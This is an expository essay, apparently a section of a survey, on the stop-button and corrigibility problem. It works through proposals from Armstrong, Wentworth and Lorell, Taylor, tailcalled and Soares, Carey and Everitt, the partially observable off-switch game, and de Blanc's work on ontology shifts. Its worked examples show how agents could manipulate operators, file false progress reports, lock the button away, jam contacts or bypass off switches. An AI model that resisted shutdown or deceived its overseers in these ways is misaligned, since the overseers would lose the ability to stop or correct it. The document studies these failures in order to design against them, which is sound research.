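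Each subagent is certain that the button will turn out its way, so they bet that whichever is right will control the agent from then on. Each expects only to gain from this bet. Until then, the agent can take an action only if both subagents expect it to do at least as well as the default. If the work subagent proposes building a successor that never shuts down, the shutdown subagent vetoes it because it expects to need a shutdown. Neither has a reason to press or protect the button, because each plans as if nothing could change the button's state. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident about this last claim than about the rest. They think bets with outside agents, who believe that the button has causes, might give their agent a reason to interfere with it.

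An example from the discussion of the proposal shows that the design depends on do(). It has three equally likely scenarios. Somebody presses the button in the first and nobody does in the second, and both scenarios are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the agent wins a lottery that gives it control of the button, which is worth 6 to the work subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The subagents must decide in advance what to do with the button if the agent wins.

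Suppose the subagents condition on the button's state instead of intervening on it. If the plan is to press the button after a lottery win, the work subagent expects 0, the value of the only scenario without a press. The shutdown subagent averages 0 and −6 and expects −3. If the plan is to leave the button unpressed after a win, the work subagent averages 0 and 6 and expects 3, while the shutdown subagent expects 0. Both therefore agree to manipulate the button by leaving it unpressed after a win, which adds the win to the scenarios the work subagent averages and removes it from those the shutdown subagent averages. Under do(), each subagent holds the button in one position across all three scenarios, so this agreement gains them nothing.

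A commenter on the proposal raised a dilemma about where to intervene. If the subagents are certain only about the button, they are still uncertain about the signal that transmits its state to the rest of the system, so they may want to tamper with the signal. If designers make them certain about the signal instead, the subagents won't bother to include the equipment that carries it when they copy themselves, so the copies will have no working stop button.

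Wentworth and Lorell replied that the agent would interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate. Each subagent expects the button's state to favour it, so each loses if the signal doesn't match that state. Wentworth and Lorell were content for the agent to copy itself, as long as the copies respect the shutdown signal.

The reply still works in the false-alarm case. Suppose the wire misreports the button's state 1% of the time, whether or not the button is pressed, and the shutdown subagent assigns a value of 100 to stopping and 0 to continuing to run. Both subagents take into account the resources that any work on the wire would use.

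| Action | Work subagent expects | Shutdown subagent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire alone | 99 | 99 |
| Cut it at a cost of 0.2 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Replace it with a perfect wire at a cost of 0.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The shutdown subagent vetoes cutting the wire because a press would then go unnoticed, and both subagents agree to replace the wire instead. An agent that planned only under do(button unpressed) would have preferred cutting it, which takes fewer resources. The veto therefore keeps the button working, and the replacement even improves it.

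In the copper case, the subagents plan under do(no signal received) and do(signal received). The work subagent expects 100 with the wire and 100.1 without it. The shutdown subagent expects the signal to arrive with or without the wire, so it also expects 100 with the wire and, if it values copper, 100.1 without it. Neither subagent vetoes scrapping the wire, so the agent scraps it. The reply to the commenter does not help here, because an accurate report of the button's state makes no difference to subagents that already take the signal as given. With this design, the event should be the button, because the subagents then protect the equipment downstream of it.

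The subagents do not protect what comes before the button, including the people who would press it. Another commenter pointed out that both subagents would be willing to lock the button in a vault full of sensors, with no people inside. Each subagent's plan depends entirely on reading the button correctly, and people might cut the wires or block the camera that watches it. Nobody needs to reach the button for it to be in the right position in either planning world. Wentworth and Lorell state that they are not trying to make the agent keep the button working or keep its operators safe. The design gives the agent no particular reason to avoid killing the operators as a side effect of its work.

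The default action poses another problem. A subagent that wants to shut down may prefer the seemingly safe default of doing nothing to every alternative, and veto them all. To prevent this, its utility function would have to rank some outcomes above doing nothing. To allow for a press at any time, the designers would also need one subagent for each moment when somebody might first press the button, and another for the possibility that nobody ever does.

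### An event that nobody can influence

In Armstrong's original proposal, X = 1 sets off the explosives, and X is ideally a quantum measurement. Armstrong prefers this to an event whose probability only reflects someone's ignorance, partly because the probability of a quantum outcome stays constant. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after any history, its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A quantum measurement is unriggable in this sense, but an agent can make a button press more or less likely by behaving in ways that change its operators' minds.

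A constant probability also prevents a division by zero. Suppose the event is an ordinary button press, and the agent sees a finger coming down and becomes certain that the button will be pressed. To compute the correction, it needs the average utility over worlds with this history in which no press occurs. Those worlds now have a total probability of zero, so the average is zero divided by zero, and the agent's next action depends on how its software handles an undefined value. If the measurement always has a one-in-a-million chance of X = 0, the agent still has worlds to average over, however much it learns beforehand.

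Armstrong also shows that the agent can safely compute one correction for several histories together and separate them later, if X is equally likely in all of them. Suppose a project is as likely to go well, with a utility of 100, as to go badly, with a utility of 20, and that X itself does not affect the agent's utility. With a quantum X, the average utility is 60 whether or not X happens, so the correction is correctly zero. Now let X be a button that people press 10% of the time when the project goes well and 90% of the time when it goes badly. The average utility is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 with a press and 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 without one. An agent that had not yet told the two histories apart would wrongly add 64 for a press, because people tend to press when the project is going badly.

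For the same reason, the arm that presses the button after a coin lands tails is useless if the event is quantum. The arm can only start the measurement, and by then the coin has landed tails whether X turns out to be 1 or 0. The correction therefore compares two worlds in which the agent had the same bad luck.

But a button press is useful to operators because it depends on what they have seen and what they want, and the outcome of a quantum measurement doesn't. Their decision now lies in the earlier step of starting the measurement. The agent plans as if every measurement will spare it, so if it expects to carry on afterwards as though nobody had used the detonator, it values the detonator only for the copper inside. The quantum event therefore fixes the problem with the probabilities but doesn't protect the wire. An electrical fault that sets off the explosives without a measurement is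 an omitted shutdown, which the agent has reason to prevent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to turn a meaningful event into one the agent cannot rig. In their concert example, a robot hands out wristbands to customers of drinking age and later earns its reward by serving people who have one, so it gives everybody a wristband. They replace "the customer has a wristband" with "the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked for ID". Whether this is true depends only on the customer's age, which the robot cannot change. A similar event for a stop button would be "somebody would have pressed the button if the agent had done nothing". Armstrong and O'Rourke note that such an event is no use to people who want actual control of the agent. If the operators press the button because of something the agent did, the press doesn't count, because they would not have pressed it if the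 agent had done nothing.

They also offer a version for people who do want control. The reward depends on stand-in events that the agent cannot influence, such as a human checking a random 1% of customers and finding that one is old enough. Once the real event is certain regardless of what the agent does, the agent behaves as the reward for that event requires. Designers must then find stand-ins that are tied closely enough to the button and remain possible in every history.

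### Ignoring the approaching hand

Intervening at the button has a drawback even if every part of the chain works. Taylor (2015), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised Chris Olah's idea for an agent that ignores whatever its actions achieve through a chosen variable, such as the state of a stop button. The agent can choose its action at random, and the probabilities it uses determine how likely a press is. It then compares its actions as if the chance of a press were fixed at that level. Its probabilities are optimal if no other action would score higher in this comparison than those it might take.

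Taylor's example has four actions:

- The agent shuts down immediately, which scores 10 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 if not.
- It presses its own button and then shuts down, which scores 5 with a press and 0 without.
- It makes 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button. This scores 0 with a press and 10 without.
- It destroys the button and makes 9 paperclips, which scores 0 with a press and 9 without.

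No single action is optimal. If the agent is sure to make 10 paperclips, a press is certain, and with a press it would do better to shut down. If it is sure to shut down, nobody presses, and it would do better to make paperclips. The only solution is to make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half. The chance of a press is then one half. Both actions score 5, while pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5, so the agent leaves the button alone, as intended. However, half the time it shuts down although nobody has asked it to.

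In a longer version, people press the button after the eighth paperclip, and the agent can see whether they have pressed it. Some optimal policies still make 10 paperclips half the time, continuing after the press. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this but did not find one that an agent would keep if it could change its own rules. Taylor also warns that defining the channel precisely will be difficult in practice. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* offers a different formula that makes the variable artificially independent of the agent's action, but somebody still has to choose the variable.

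The discussion of Taylor's proposal included a simple case in which ignoring the channel leads to bad work. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and any other outcome is worth nothing. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. But it treats the button as unconnected to the coin, so it puts the chance of a press at one half whichever way the coin lands. A paperclip then appears to be worth 1.5 and a staple 1, so the agent always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

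Real operators give more obvious signs of a coming press than a coin does. They may see lightning strike the agent, or notice that it has made far too many paperclips, and walk over to the button. Ideally, the agent would see the approaching hand, conclude that something is wrong and start shutting down safely, without trying to affect whether the hand arrives. An agent that plans under do(button unpressed) starts its next job as usual. An agent that plans for an even chance of a press prepares for shutdown in general, but seeing the hand does not raise the chance it plans for. Such an agent also does not avoid its button, so it may step on it if someone leaves it on the floor. Taylor mentioned a version that responds to warning signs, but it is not stable if the agent can revise its own decision rule.

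Wentworth and Lorell's subagents have the same blind spot. A commenter pointed out that their agent will bet heavily that the button's state is unrelated to whether a person presses it, and will lose money to anyone who knows better. In reply, another participant suggested adding a subagent that doesn't care what the agent does and uses the unaltered world model to make money from the other subagents' bets. Its trades would bring the agent's overall probabilities back in line with the evidence, including an approaching hand. That participant did not yet have a good argument either way on whether the added subagent would also bring back the incentive to influence the button.

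## Can the event be the human's decision instead?

Pressing the stop button matters because it carries out somebody's decision. An agent that is indifferent to the button or to the signal has no reason to prevent a press, but it may still mislead the person who would make it. Suppose a false progress report saves the agent work worth 0.01 and also hides a fault that would have led the operators to press. If the agent plans in a world where nobody presses, it loses nothing by preventing the press, so it sends the false report.

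The probability of a press also leaves out what the operators use the button for. A commenter on a set of theorems about shutdown imagined an agent tasked with keeping that probability constant. Human reactions disturb the probability more than anything else, so the agent could do this well by killing everyone and letting a random number generator press the button. The theorems' author replied that the theorems require only that the agent lack a preference when it can influence nothing but the chance of shutdown.

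An indifferent agent has no such task, so it has no reason to install the random device. But it also has no reason to object to one that leaves the probability of a press unchanged. Suppose one job in ten is harmful, and operators press the button during exactly those jobs. A device that presses at random during one job in ten keeps the probability the same, but it lets nine in ten of the harmful jobs continue and interrupts a tenth of the harmless ones. Operators need shutdowns to follow from their decisions, so some designers have tried to make the agent indifferent to the decision instead of the press.

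### Rewarding the link between a wish and a shutdown

The forum author tailcalled makes such a proposal in *Stop button*. Let V be the agent's original utility function, and let B measure whether the button gets pressed and the agent shuts down, say within a minute. The new utility function is

U = B_s + V_f.

B_s is the value B would have if a human tried to press the button, and V_f is the value V would have if no human tried. To compute each term, the agent uses do() on the variable "a human wants to press the button", which leaves the hand, the button and the wire working as usual.

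The numbers below are invented. B is worth 1 if the agent stops, and V is worth 1 if it works undisturbed.

| What the agent does | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and leaves the button within reach | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Locks the button away | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Frightens people so that they want to press | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Replaces people with a device that presses 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

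The random device scores badly because it breaks the link between people wanting the agent to stop and the agent stopping. For the same reason, the agent wants the wire to work and people to be able to reach the button. If people grew so fond of the agent that they decided to destroy the button, the agent would have a reason to talk them out of it.

The design also creates less welcome incentives. A person might trip on the way to the button, so the agent gains by monitoring people closely and pressing the button for them as soon as it is sure they want it pressed. It also gains by keeping people alive, because dead people can't want anything, and tailcalled admits that it might keep them alive in terrible conditions. The design doesn't motivate the agent to please anyone, because in the world it plans for, people don't turn against it after bad work.

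The model also still omits some shutdowns. Something other than a human may press the button, which lowers V_f, so the agent has some reason to guard against accidents or to hand its work to a successor without a button. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, the agent stops on request but its drones carry on and kill everyone, and both terms are still high. The agent could also arrange for something to restart it after the shutdown, because B covers only the shutdown itself. In another scenario, aliens tamper with people's brains to make them want to press the button, and the agent complies by pressing it, so the modeled event occurs even though nobody would call it a human decision.

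### Finding out which case applies

Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, tested the proposal with a two-day scenario. On Monday the agent's prospects worsen, and shutdown begins to look attractive. The agent doesn't frighten people into pressing the button, because in its calculation nothing it does can change whether they want to press it. On Tuesday it does something terrible, and people want to stop it. Soares asked why the agent would not then lock the doors to the button, since this wish has ordinary causes and was not set from outside. tailcalled pointed out that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If people are already trying to press the button, the world in which they try is the real one, and locking the doors there forfeits B_s.

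Another commenter found a problem that arises after someone presses the button. Suppose the agent has to shut itself down and scores each action separately. Shutting down earns B_s but gives up V_f, because in the second world nobody tried to press the button and the agent has stopped unnecessarily. Continuing to work earns V_f but gives up B_s. Neither score depends on whether anyone has actually pressed the button. If V is worth more than B, the agent keeps working even when someone presses it, and if B is worth more, the agent shuts down even when nobody has.

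This problem disappears if the agent scores whole policies, as tailcalled intended. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation. The policy "stop if somebody tries to press, otherwise keep working" does well in both worlds and earns the full 2. An agent that follows the best policy behaves as though it considered it equally likely that it should stop or continue, and treated people's wishes as evidence about which it should do.

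In tailcalled's version, people may press the button by accident or because someone forces them, but they cannot want to press it by mistake. The agent may still misjudge what they want, for instance if somebody has faked the camera image. If it assigns probability p to people wanting to stop it, shutting down is worth p × B and carrying on is worth (1 − p) × V. With B = 1 and V = 100, it shuts down only when it is more than 99% sure that they want to stop it, and it has a reason to disable anything that would stop it sooner. As tailcalled acknowledged, the designers have to choose B and V to balance the risk of shutting down when people don't want it to against the risk of carrying on when they want it to stop.

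Soares argued that such an agent would also want to settle the question early, and that frightening people might do this with the least loss of V. Suppose that keeping the button working lowers V by 0.2, while frightening people once lowers it by 0.05. An agent that maintains the button throughout scores 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. It could instead frighten people first, then cooperate if they go for the button and scrap the button if they don't, which would score 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. This policy works if people in the first case still react to threats as ordinary people do, while something holds back the people in the second case.

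Tailcalled's remedy is to make people's wish independent of the agent's behaviour in both cases, so that frightening them reveals nothing about what they wish. People might hide their wish from an agent that threatened them, whereas an accessible button lets them show it at once. The model also has to allow for people changing their minds. In one version, a first coin toss sets whether people want to stop the agent, and a second toss at some unknown later date sets it again and decides which term of U counts. Soares worked through this version with a half-life of one year for the wait. In its first few days the agent resists shutdown, because the toss that matters has probably not happened yet, but after twenty years it takes people's wishes seriously.

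Soares eventually restated the idea in a more robust form. The agent is certain that its behaviour cannot affect how people's desire to stop it changes over time. Its utility is B if the desire ever passes a fixed threshold, and V otherwise. tailcalled saw a different flaw in this version. If endless random tosses drive the desire, it will almost certainly pass the threshold some day, so the agent might as well press the button immediately.

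Soares still credited the proposal with the useful insight that an agent sees no benefit in deceiving people about its purposes if it assumes it cannot affect their desire to stop it. The assumption is false, though, so the agent would lose bets to people who know better, as Wentworth and Lorell's subagents would. In tailcalled's example, the agent takes a $100,000 bet that it can do something very unsafe without anyone shutting it down.

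### Training with altered people

The agent also has to acquire this assumption. In tailcalled's plan, a neural network learns one model of physics and another of people, and the two exchange information only through people's bodies. Trainers can then swap in people who want to press the button, or people who never do. They adjust the agent's policy to raise B in simulations with the first kind and V in simulations with the second.

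In all of these simulations, whether people want to stop the agent is unrelated to what the agent does. Soares expected a capable agent to find this strange, because everything else it observes fits ordinary cause and effect. It would suppose that some outside force was controlling whether people wanted to stop it. After deployment, it would discover that the force was gone. Neither term of its utility function would then clearly apply, and it might prevent its own shutdown while it waited for the force to return.

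In reply, tailcalled said that neural networks learn whatever exceptions their training data contain, and that nothing in these data rewards a network for discovering that people react to it. Soares answered that abilities learned for one purpose carry over to others. Evolution never directly rewarded the invention of condoms, but it rewarded general ingenuity, which people used to invent them. Being able to work out what is going on helps an agent make paperclips, so training would probably produce that skill, and the agent could then apply it to its operators.

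In a follow-up post, tailcalled conceded part of this argument. The post first repairs an ambiguity, since people can try to stop an agent at many different times and in many different ways. B_s becomes an average over a distribution S of ways in which people might want to stop the agent, and V_f an average over a distribution F of ways in which they might not:

U = 𝔼(B_s, with s drawn from S) + 𝔼(V_f, with f drawn from F).

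The post then considers an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training run, the trainers secretly choose a dish, people spontaneously ask for it, and the AI earns its reward by providing it. At a real meetup, people object to a dish just after the AI has suggested it. One objection might be a coincidence, but after several the AI will conclude that people are reacting to its suggestions. Their remarks are then no longer evidence of which dish the trainers chose, so the AI has no reason to act on them.

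Training can hardly prevent this. Suppose an objection follows a suggestion by chance one time in ten. Six in a row then occur once in a million times, so a network that ignores objections after six in a row does almost as well in training. In tailcalled's view, a stop button avoids the problem because it needs only one bit of information. The agent shuts down at the first sign that somebody wants to stop it, before it can gather enough evidence to tell real people from simulated ones. This works only if the agent treats the first sign as enough. An agent that must be 99% sure before shutting down has to keep watching, and the longer it watches, the more it learns about how people react to it.

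Trainers could also make the simulated people more realistic by predicting how people would react to the agent and changing only whether they try to stop it. But these reactions would depend on the agent's policy, so the agent would again have a reason to influence them. An optimisation method that ignored this dependence might remove that reason, but tailcalled doubted that such a method would behave predictably.

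### Requests from people who know enough

Even if training succeeds, the agent may mislead people for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt analyse this possibility in their model, which separates the human's request from the actual shutdown. Their causal indifference has the same form as tailcalled's formula, with the request in place of the wish.

Carey and Everitt call a human vigilant if that person requests shutdown whenever their expected utility, given what they know, is lower if the agent continues than if it stops. The calculation uses the agent's actual policy, including what it will do later. A vigilant human may request shutdown too often, and someone who always requests it is vigilant however little they know. People who know more about the agent's plans can stay vigilant with fewer requests.

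Vigilance protects people only if the agent is also obedient and cautious. An agent is obedient if it and its subagents stop whenever a human requests it. It is cautious if stopping it would not leave people with expected utility below zero, the neutral level. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, and even a vigilant human would then have no reason to stop it.

If all three properties hold, the human's expected utility is at least zero. The vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore no worse than always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping has an expected utility of at least zero. The three properties still allow some manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into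 giving it more computing power, as long as they gain on balance.

Indifference alone does not produce vigilance. To prove that causal indifference is enough, Carey and Everitt must assume that the best policies under its objective are cautious and keep the human vigilant, and that some obedient policy exists. For ordinary utility indifference, they assume that any first action the agent might choose under its objective preserves vigilance, that every policy leaves some chance of both a request and no request, and that stopping is never harmful on average. They also need the stronger assumption about subagents described earlier. Even then, they prove only that the agent obeys the requests it actually receives, not that it would obey any request it might have received.

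Without vigilance, an indifferent agent can leave the human worse off than shutting down would, as a small counterexample shows. A human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and normally asks for it exactly when they want it. The agent can first manipulate the human, which earns it a little extra reward but may stop the human from asking. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human and then obey whatever request arrives. Sometimes a human who wants shutdown doesn't ask for it and ends up with a utility of −4. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0. The agent gains nothing from changing the request itself. It manipulates for the extra reward, just as the agent with the progress report lied to save itself some work.

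Carey and Everitt also consider requiring vigilance directly, with an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to obedience, caution and certain vigilance. The algorithm is safe by definition if any policy meets these constraints. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and if designers knew that function, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a stop button. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents that explain the consequences of their plans, and interpretability tools that detect lies. They expect some of these methods to fall short of certainty. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but it requires the agent to understand what counts as shutdown.

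### When people and the agent know different things

Information matters even if the agent wants exactly what its operators want. In the original off-switch game, an assistant is unsure what a human prefers and can act, shut down or wait for the human to decide. A rational human who knows everything the assistant knows will decide at least as well as it would, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows this much. The human and the assistant each make their own observation, and both still receive the same payoff.

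In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and the human doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

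| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of 3 or −5 and does best to switch the assistant off. On version 2.0, the human faces an even chance of −1 or 5 and lets it run the code. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human follows the same rule as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best pair of policies, and under it the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time. When the assistant does wait, the human can infer that the code is modern.

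Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. They also prove that if the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. Between these extremes, telling the human more can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits and the average payoff is 1. When the human sees the full number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of its two kinds of code without asking.

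Letting the assistant send messages doesn't reliably help. If it can report everything it has seen, it can always defer to the human. But if its set of messages is limited, adding just one can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. The problem can also arise with a human who ignores what the assistant's waiting reveals. Giving that human more information can even lower the payoff, in which case the assistant has a reason to keep them less informed.

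These assistants avoid the off switch for the human's benefit, at least as the payoff measures it. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything people want, so bypassing the switch could be harmful even if it raises the payoff. Their model also has only one round, a rational human and no penalty for asking. Real operators are not always rational, and an agent indifferent to their decision has no reason of its own to tell them what they need to know.

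### Is a wish to stop the agent easier to specify?

A design based on human wishes makes progress only if the wish it uses is easier to specify than human wishes in general. One commenter on tailcalled's proposal made this point and thought it plausible but unclear that "the human wants to press the button" would qualify. In its favour, this wish concerns one person and one act at one time, and people who can reach the button usually reveal the wish by pressing. tailcalled doubted that anyone could infer human values in general from behaviour, and preferred to fix simple, concrete actions in the agent's model. Even "people trust the AI" seemed much harder to define than "people try to press the button".

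In practice, tailcalled specifies the wish through such actions. In a simple grid world, for instance, the trainers would give the simulated human a reward or a penalty for pressing the button. The simulated attempts must also be realistic and cover most of the ways people might try to shut the agent down. If every simulated person walks to the button, the agent has not learned to respond to someone who has the same wish but telephones the power company, and that call is an omitted shutdown.

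Designers could define the wish more broadly, as any desire that the agent stop, but the agent would then have to recognise that desire without a button press. Designers would also have to find the desire inside the agent's model and decide whose desire counts. At one extreme, tailcalled's original wording lets the agent continue only if no human anywhere wants to stop it. If only people nearby count, designers must still decide what the agent should do when nobody is nearby.

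Whichever definition the designers choose, "wants to stop it" is probably easier to specify than "would want to stop it if properly informed". Operators who read the false progress report, for example, don't want to stop the agent, so an agent that responds perfectly to their wish keeps working. To count the report as interference, the designers would have to specify which facts the operators need, and that depends on what the operators value.

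## How can designers point to the event when the agent's concepts change?

Designers have to define a shutdown event in terms of a particular world model. If the agent later adopts a model that predicts better, the definition may refer to states that the agent no longer uses. This is the ontology problem. Unlike the amendments discussed earlier, it can make the definition stop working without anyone deciding to change it.

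The pointer problem can arise even if the agent's model never changes. "Somebody has pressed the button" is a variable in the designer's model, and the agent's model may have no exact counterpart. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown proposal, Carey's co-author on *Human Control* listed ontological problems among the main problems that remain, along with the difficulty of keeping an agent from overriding its built-in false beliefs.

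Designers could avoid the ontology problem by never letting the model change. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes a self-driving car of this kind. Engineers designed most of the car's model, so it fits within a human model of the world, and they could specify that the car must wait for a cyclist approaching on its right. Hibbard expects later systems to learn models more complex than human ones, which would make such safeguards hard to build in.

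Designers could also define the event by what the agent observes, as Soares and colleagues do with their set Press. The agent's possible observations stay the same even when the concepts it uses to explain them change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) finds this solution unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. De Blanc therefore looks for a way to carry a definition about the world from one model to the next.

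### Matching two models by their dynamics

De Blanc's agent starts with an ontology, O₀, for which a programmer has written a utility function U. It then comes to prefer another ontology, O₁. Both are models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a state and produces an observation. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The two models have the same actions and observations but different states.

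The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can value a new state by translating it and applying U. The map may send one new state to several old states with different probabilities. A second map, which I will write as ψ, goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible:

ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x,

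A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

In the first expression, φ translates a new state into old terms, the old model predicts the effect of action x, and ψ translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. In the second line, the translated states should produce the right observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse prediction of the other. The best choice of φ and ψ is the one with the smallest total divergence.

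De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to be at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A program that started from random maps between the old and new positions and improved them step by step found several local optima. In the best result from ten runs, each end in the five-position model matched the same end in the four-position model, and the middle position of the five matched each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The translated utility was, as hoped, 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere.

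The uncertain middle position did no harm there because the agent's goal concerned only the end. But a shutdown definition may depend on exactly the state that is hard to translate.

### A button with three states

In this invented example, the agent's old model has two states, "pressed" and "not pressed". The agent then learns that the button closes an electrical contact, and that a program sets a flag in memory when it detects the closed contact. The agent can also see a status lamp.

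| Model | State | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Pressed | Red 90%, dark 10% |
| Old | Not pressed | Green 90%, dark 10% |
| New | Contact closed, flag set | Red 90%, dark 10% |
| New | Contact closed, flag not set | Always dark |
| New | Contact open | Green 90%, dark 10% |

To keep the calculation short, suppose the agent can only wait and every state persists. "Contact closed, flag set" then matches "pressed", and "contact open" matches "not pressed". The middle state is ambiguous because a dark lamp is equally likely in both old states and both persist, so neither the observations nor the dynamics favour one translation.

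Two maps therefore fit equally well. One translates the middle state as "pressed" and the other as "not pressed", and each has a total mismatch of about 4.0, using natural logarithms. Splitting the middle state evenly, as in the corridor, gives a mismatch of about 4.8. With a program like de Blanc's, the random starting point could decide what counts as a press. If the lamp occasionally showed green in the middle state, "not pressed" would fit better, even though the lamp's colour doesn't affect whether the operators want the agent to stop.

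The choice changes what the agent does beforehand. Suppose running is worth 100 to the agent and being stopped is worth 0, and the agent plans as if the modeled event will not occur. Ignoring full presses, there is a 2% chance that the contact will close without setting the flag, after which the operators pull the plug. The agent can jam the contact open, which lowers its utility by 1.

| Translation of the middle state | Leave the contact alone | Jam it open |
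|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Pressed | 100 | 100 − 1 = 99 |

If the middle state counts as "not pressed", the agent jams the contact, which also stops the button from working for ordinary presses. The agent is indifferent to those presses, so it has no reason to avoid this. If the middle state counts as "pressed", the compensation term covers the agent's loss, and the agent leaves the contact alone. Splitting the middle state evenly between the two would cover about half the loss, so the agent would keep about half its reason to jam the contact.

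The choice also affects what the agent does once the contact has closed. Under "not pressed" it keeps working although somebody may have pushed the button, and under "pressed" it shuts down even if dirt has closed the contact and nobody wants it to stop. Designers would probably want "pressed" if the program is slow to notice a push and "not pressed" if the contact is faulty. The old definition could not distinguish these cases, and matching the two models more accurately would not change that.

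### Finer divisions and shifted boundaries

Some changes of model are harmless. Armstrong's Lemma 3.1 is the result, mentioned earlier, that lets an agent correct several histories together and separate them later. Take any collection of Armstrong's groups of worlds that share a history up to X. Let S₁ contain all their worlds with X = 1 and S₀ all those with X = 0, and write V for the expected value under the corrected utility function v. Then

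V(S₁) = V(S₀).

The correction balances each group. Because X is equally likely in every group, S₁ and S₀ give the groups the same relative weights.

Suppose an agent cannot yet tell whether its battery is full or nearly flat, and considers both equally likely. Running is worth 100 with a full battery and 40 with a flat one, and being stopped is worth 10 in either case. The agent expects 70 from running, so it adds 70 − 10 = 60 to the value of worlds in which it stops. Once it can tell the two cases apart, it should add 90 if the battery is full and 30 if it is flat. These corrections average 60, which matches the earlier one. The agent still needs to make the change, because with a full battery a correction of 60 would leave shutdown worth 30 less than running.

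The lemma applies when every new group lies inside an old one and the boundary of X stays in the same place. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that changes of ontology pose many different problems that need different methods, and that changes of granularity are one broad category. The lemma covers a favourable case of granularity change. It does not cover a new group that contains worlds from both sides of the old boundary.

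To see the difference, imagine one group of ten equally likely worlds after the correction. Five are "pressed" worlds worth 100 each. The other five are "not pressed" worlds. Four of these are worth 125 each, and the fifth, in which the contact closed without setting the flag and the operators pulled the plug, is worth 0. Both sets average 100, so the agent is indifferent between them.

The agent's new model sorts worlds by whether the contact is closed or open. "Contact closed" includes the five old "pressed" worlds and the world worth 0, so its average value is 500/6, or about 83. "Contact open" includes only the four worlds worth 125. An agent that was indifferent to presses now gains about 42 by opening a closed contact.

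Designers could restore indifference by recalculating the correction with the contact as X. But they would first have to decide that the contact is the event they meant, and a later model might divide the worlds differently again.

### Diamonds and buttons

De Blanc assumes that somebody can write both models out as matrices. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have worked on a broader problem called ontology identification. The problem is how to keep a goal attached to the same things in the world when designers don't know what the agent's model will look like. The article *ontology identification* illustrates this with an agent that has unlimited computing power and only one goal, to make as much diamond as possible. The example uses diamond as an easy target, since it consists of carbon atoms that are each bound to four others.

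One version of the agent considers every computer program that might predict its observations. The designers know which outputs of a program stand for the webcam's readings, but they have no general way to find the diamonds the program represents. A second version considers only universes made of classical, indivisible atoms, in which carbon is easy to find. This agent cannot directly represent a universe with atomic nuclei. Its simplest explanation of quantum experiments is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer.

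A shutdown definition could stop referring to anything in the same way. Suppose it counts only worlds with a basic property called PRESSED, and the agent's new model contains contacts, currents and registers but no such property. If the operators press the button in 30% of cases, the definition now omits all of those shutdowns. If running is worth 100 to the agent and being stopped is worth 0, it will now give up as much as 30 to disable the button, when before it would have given up nothing.

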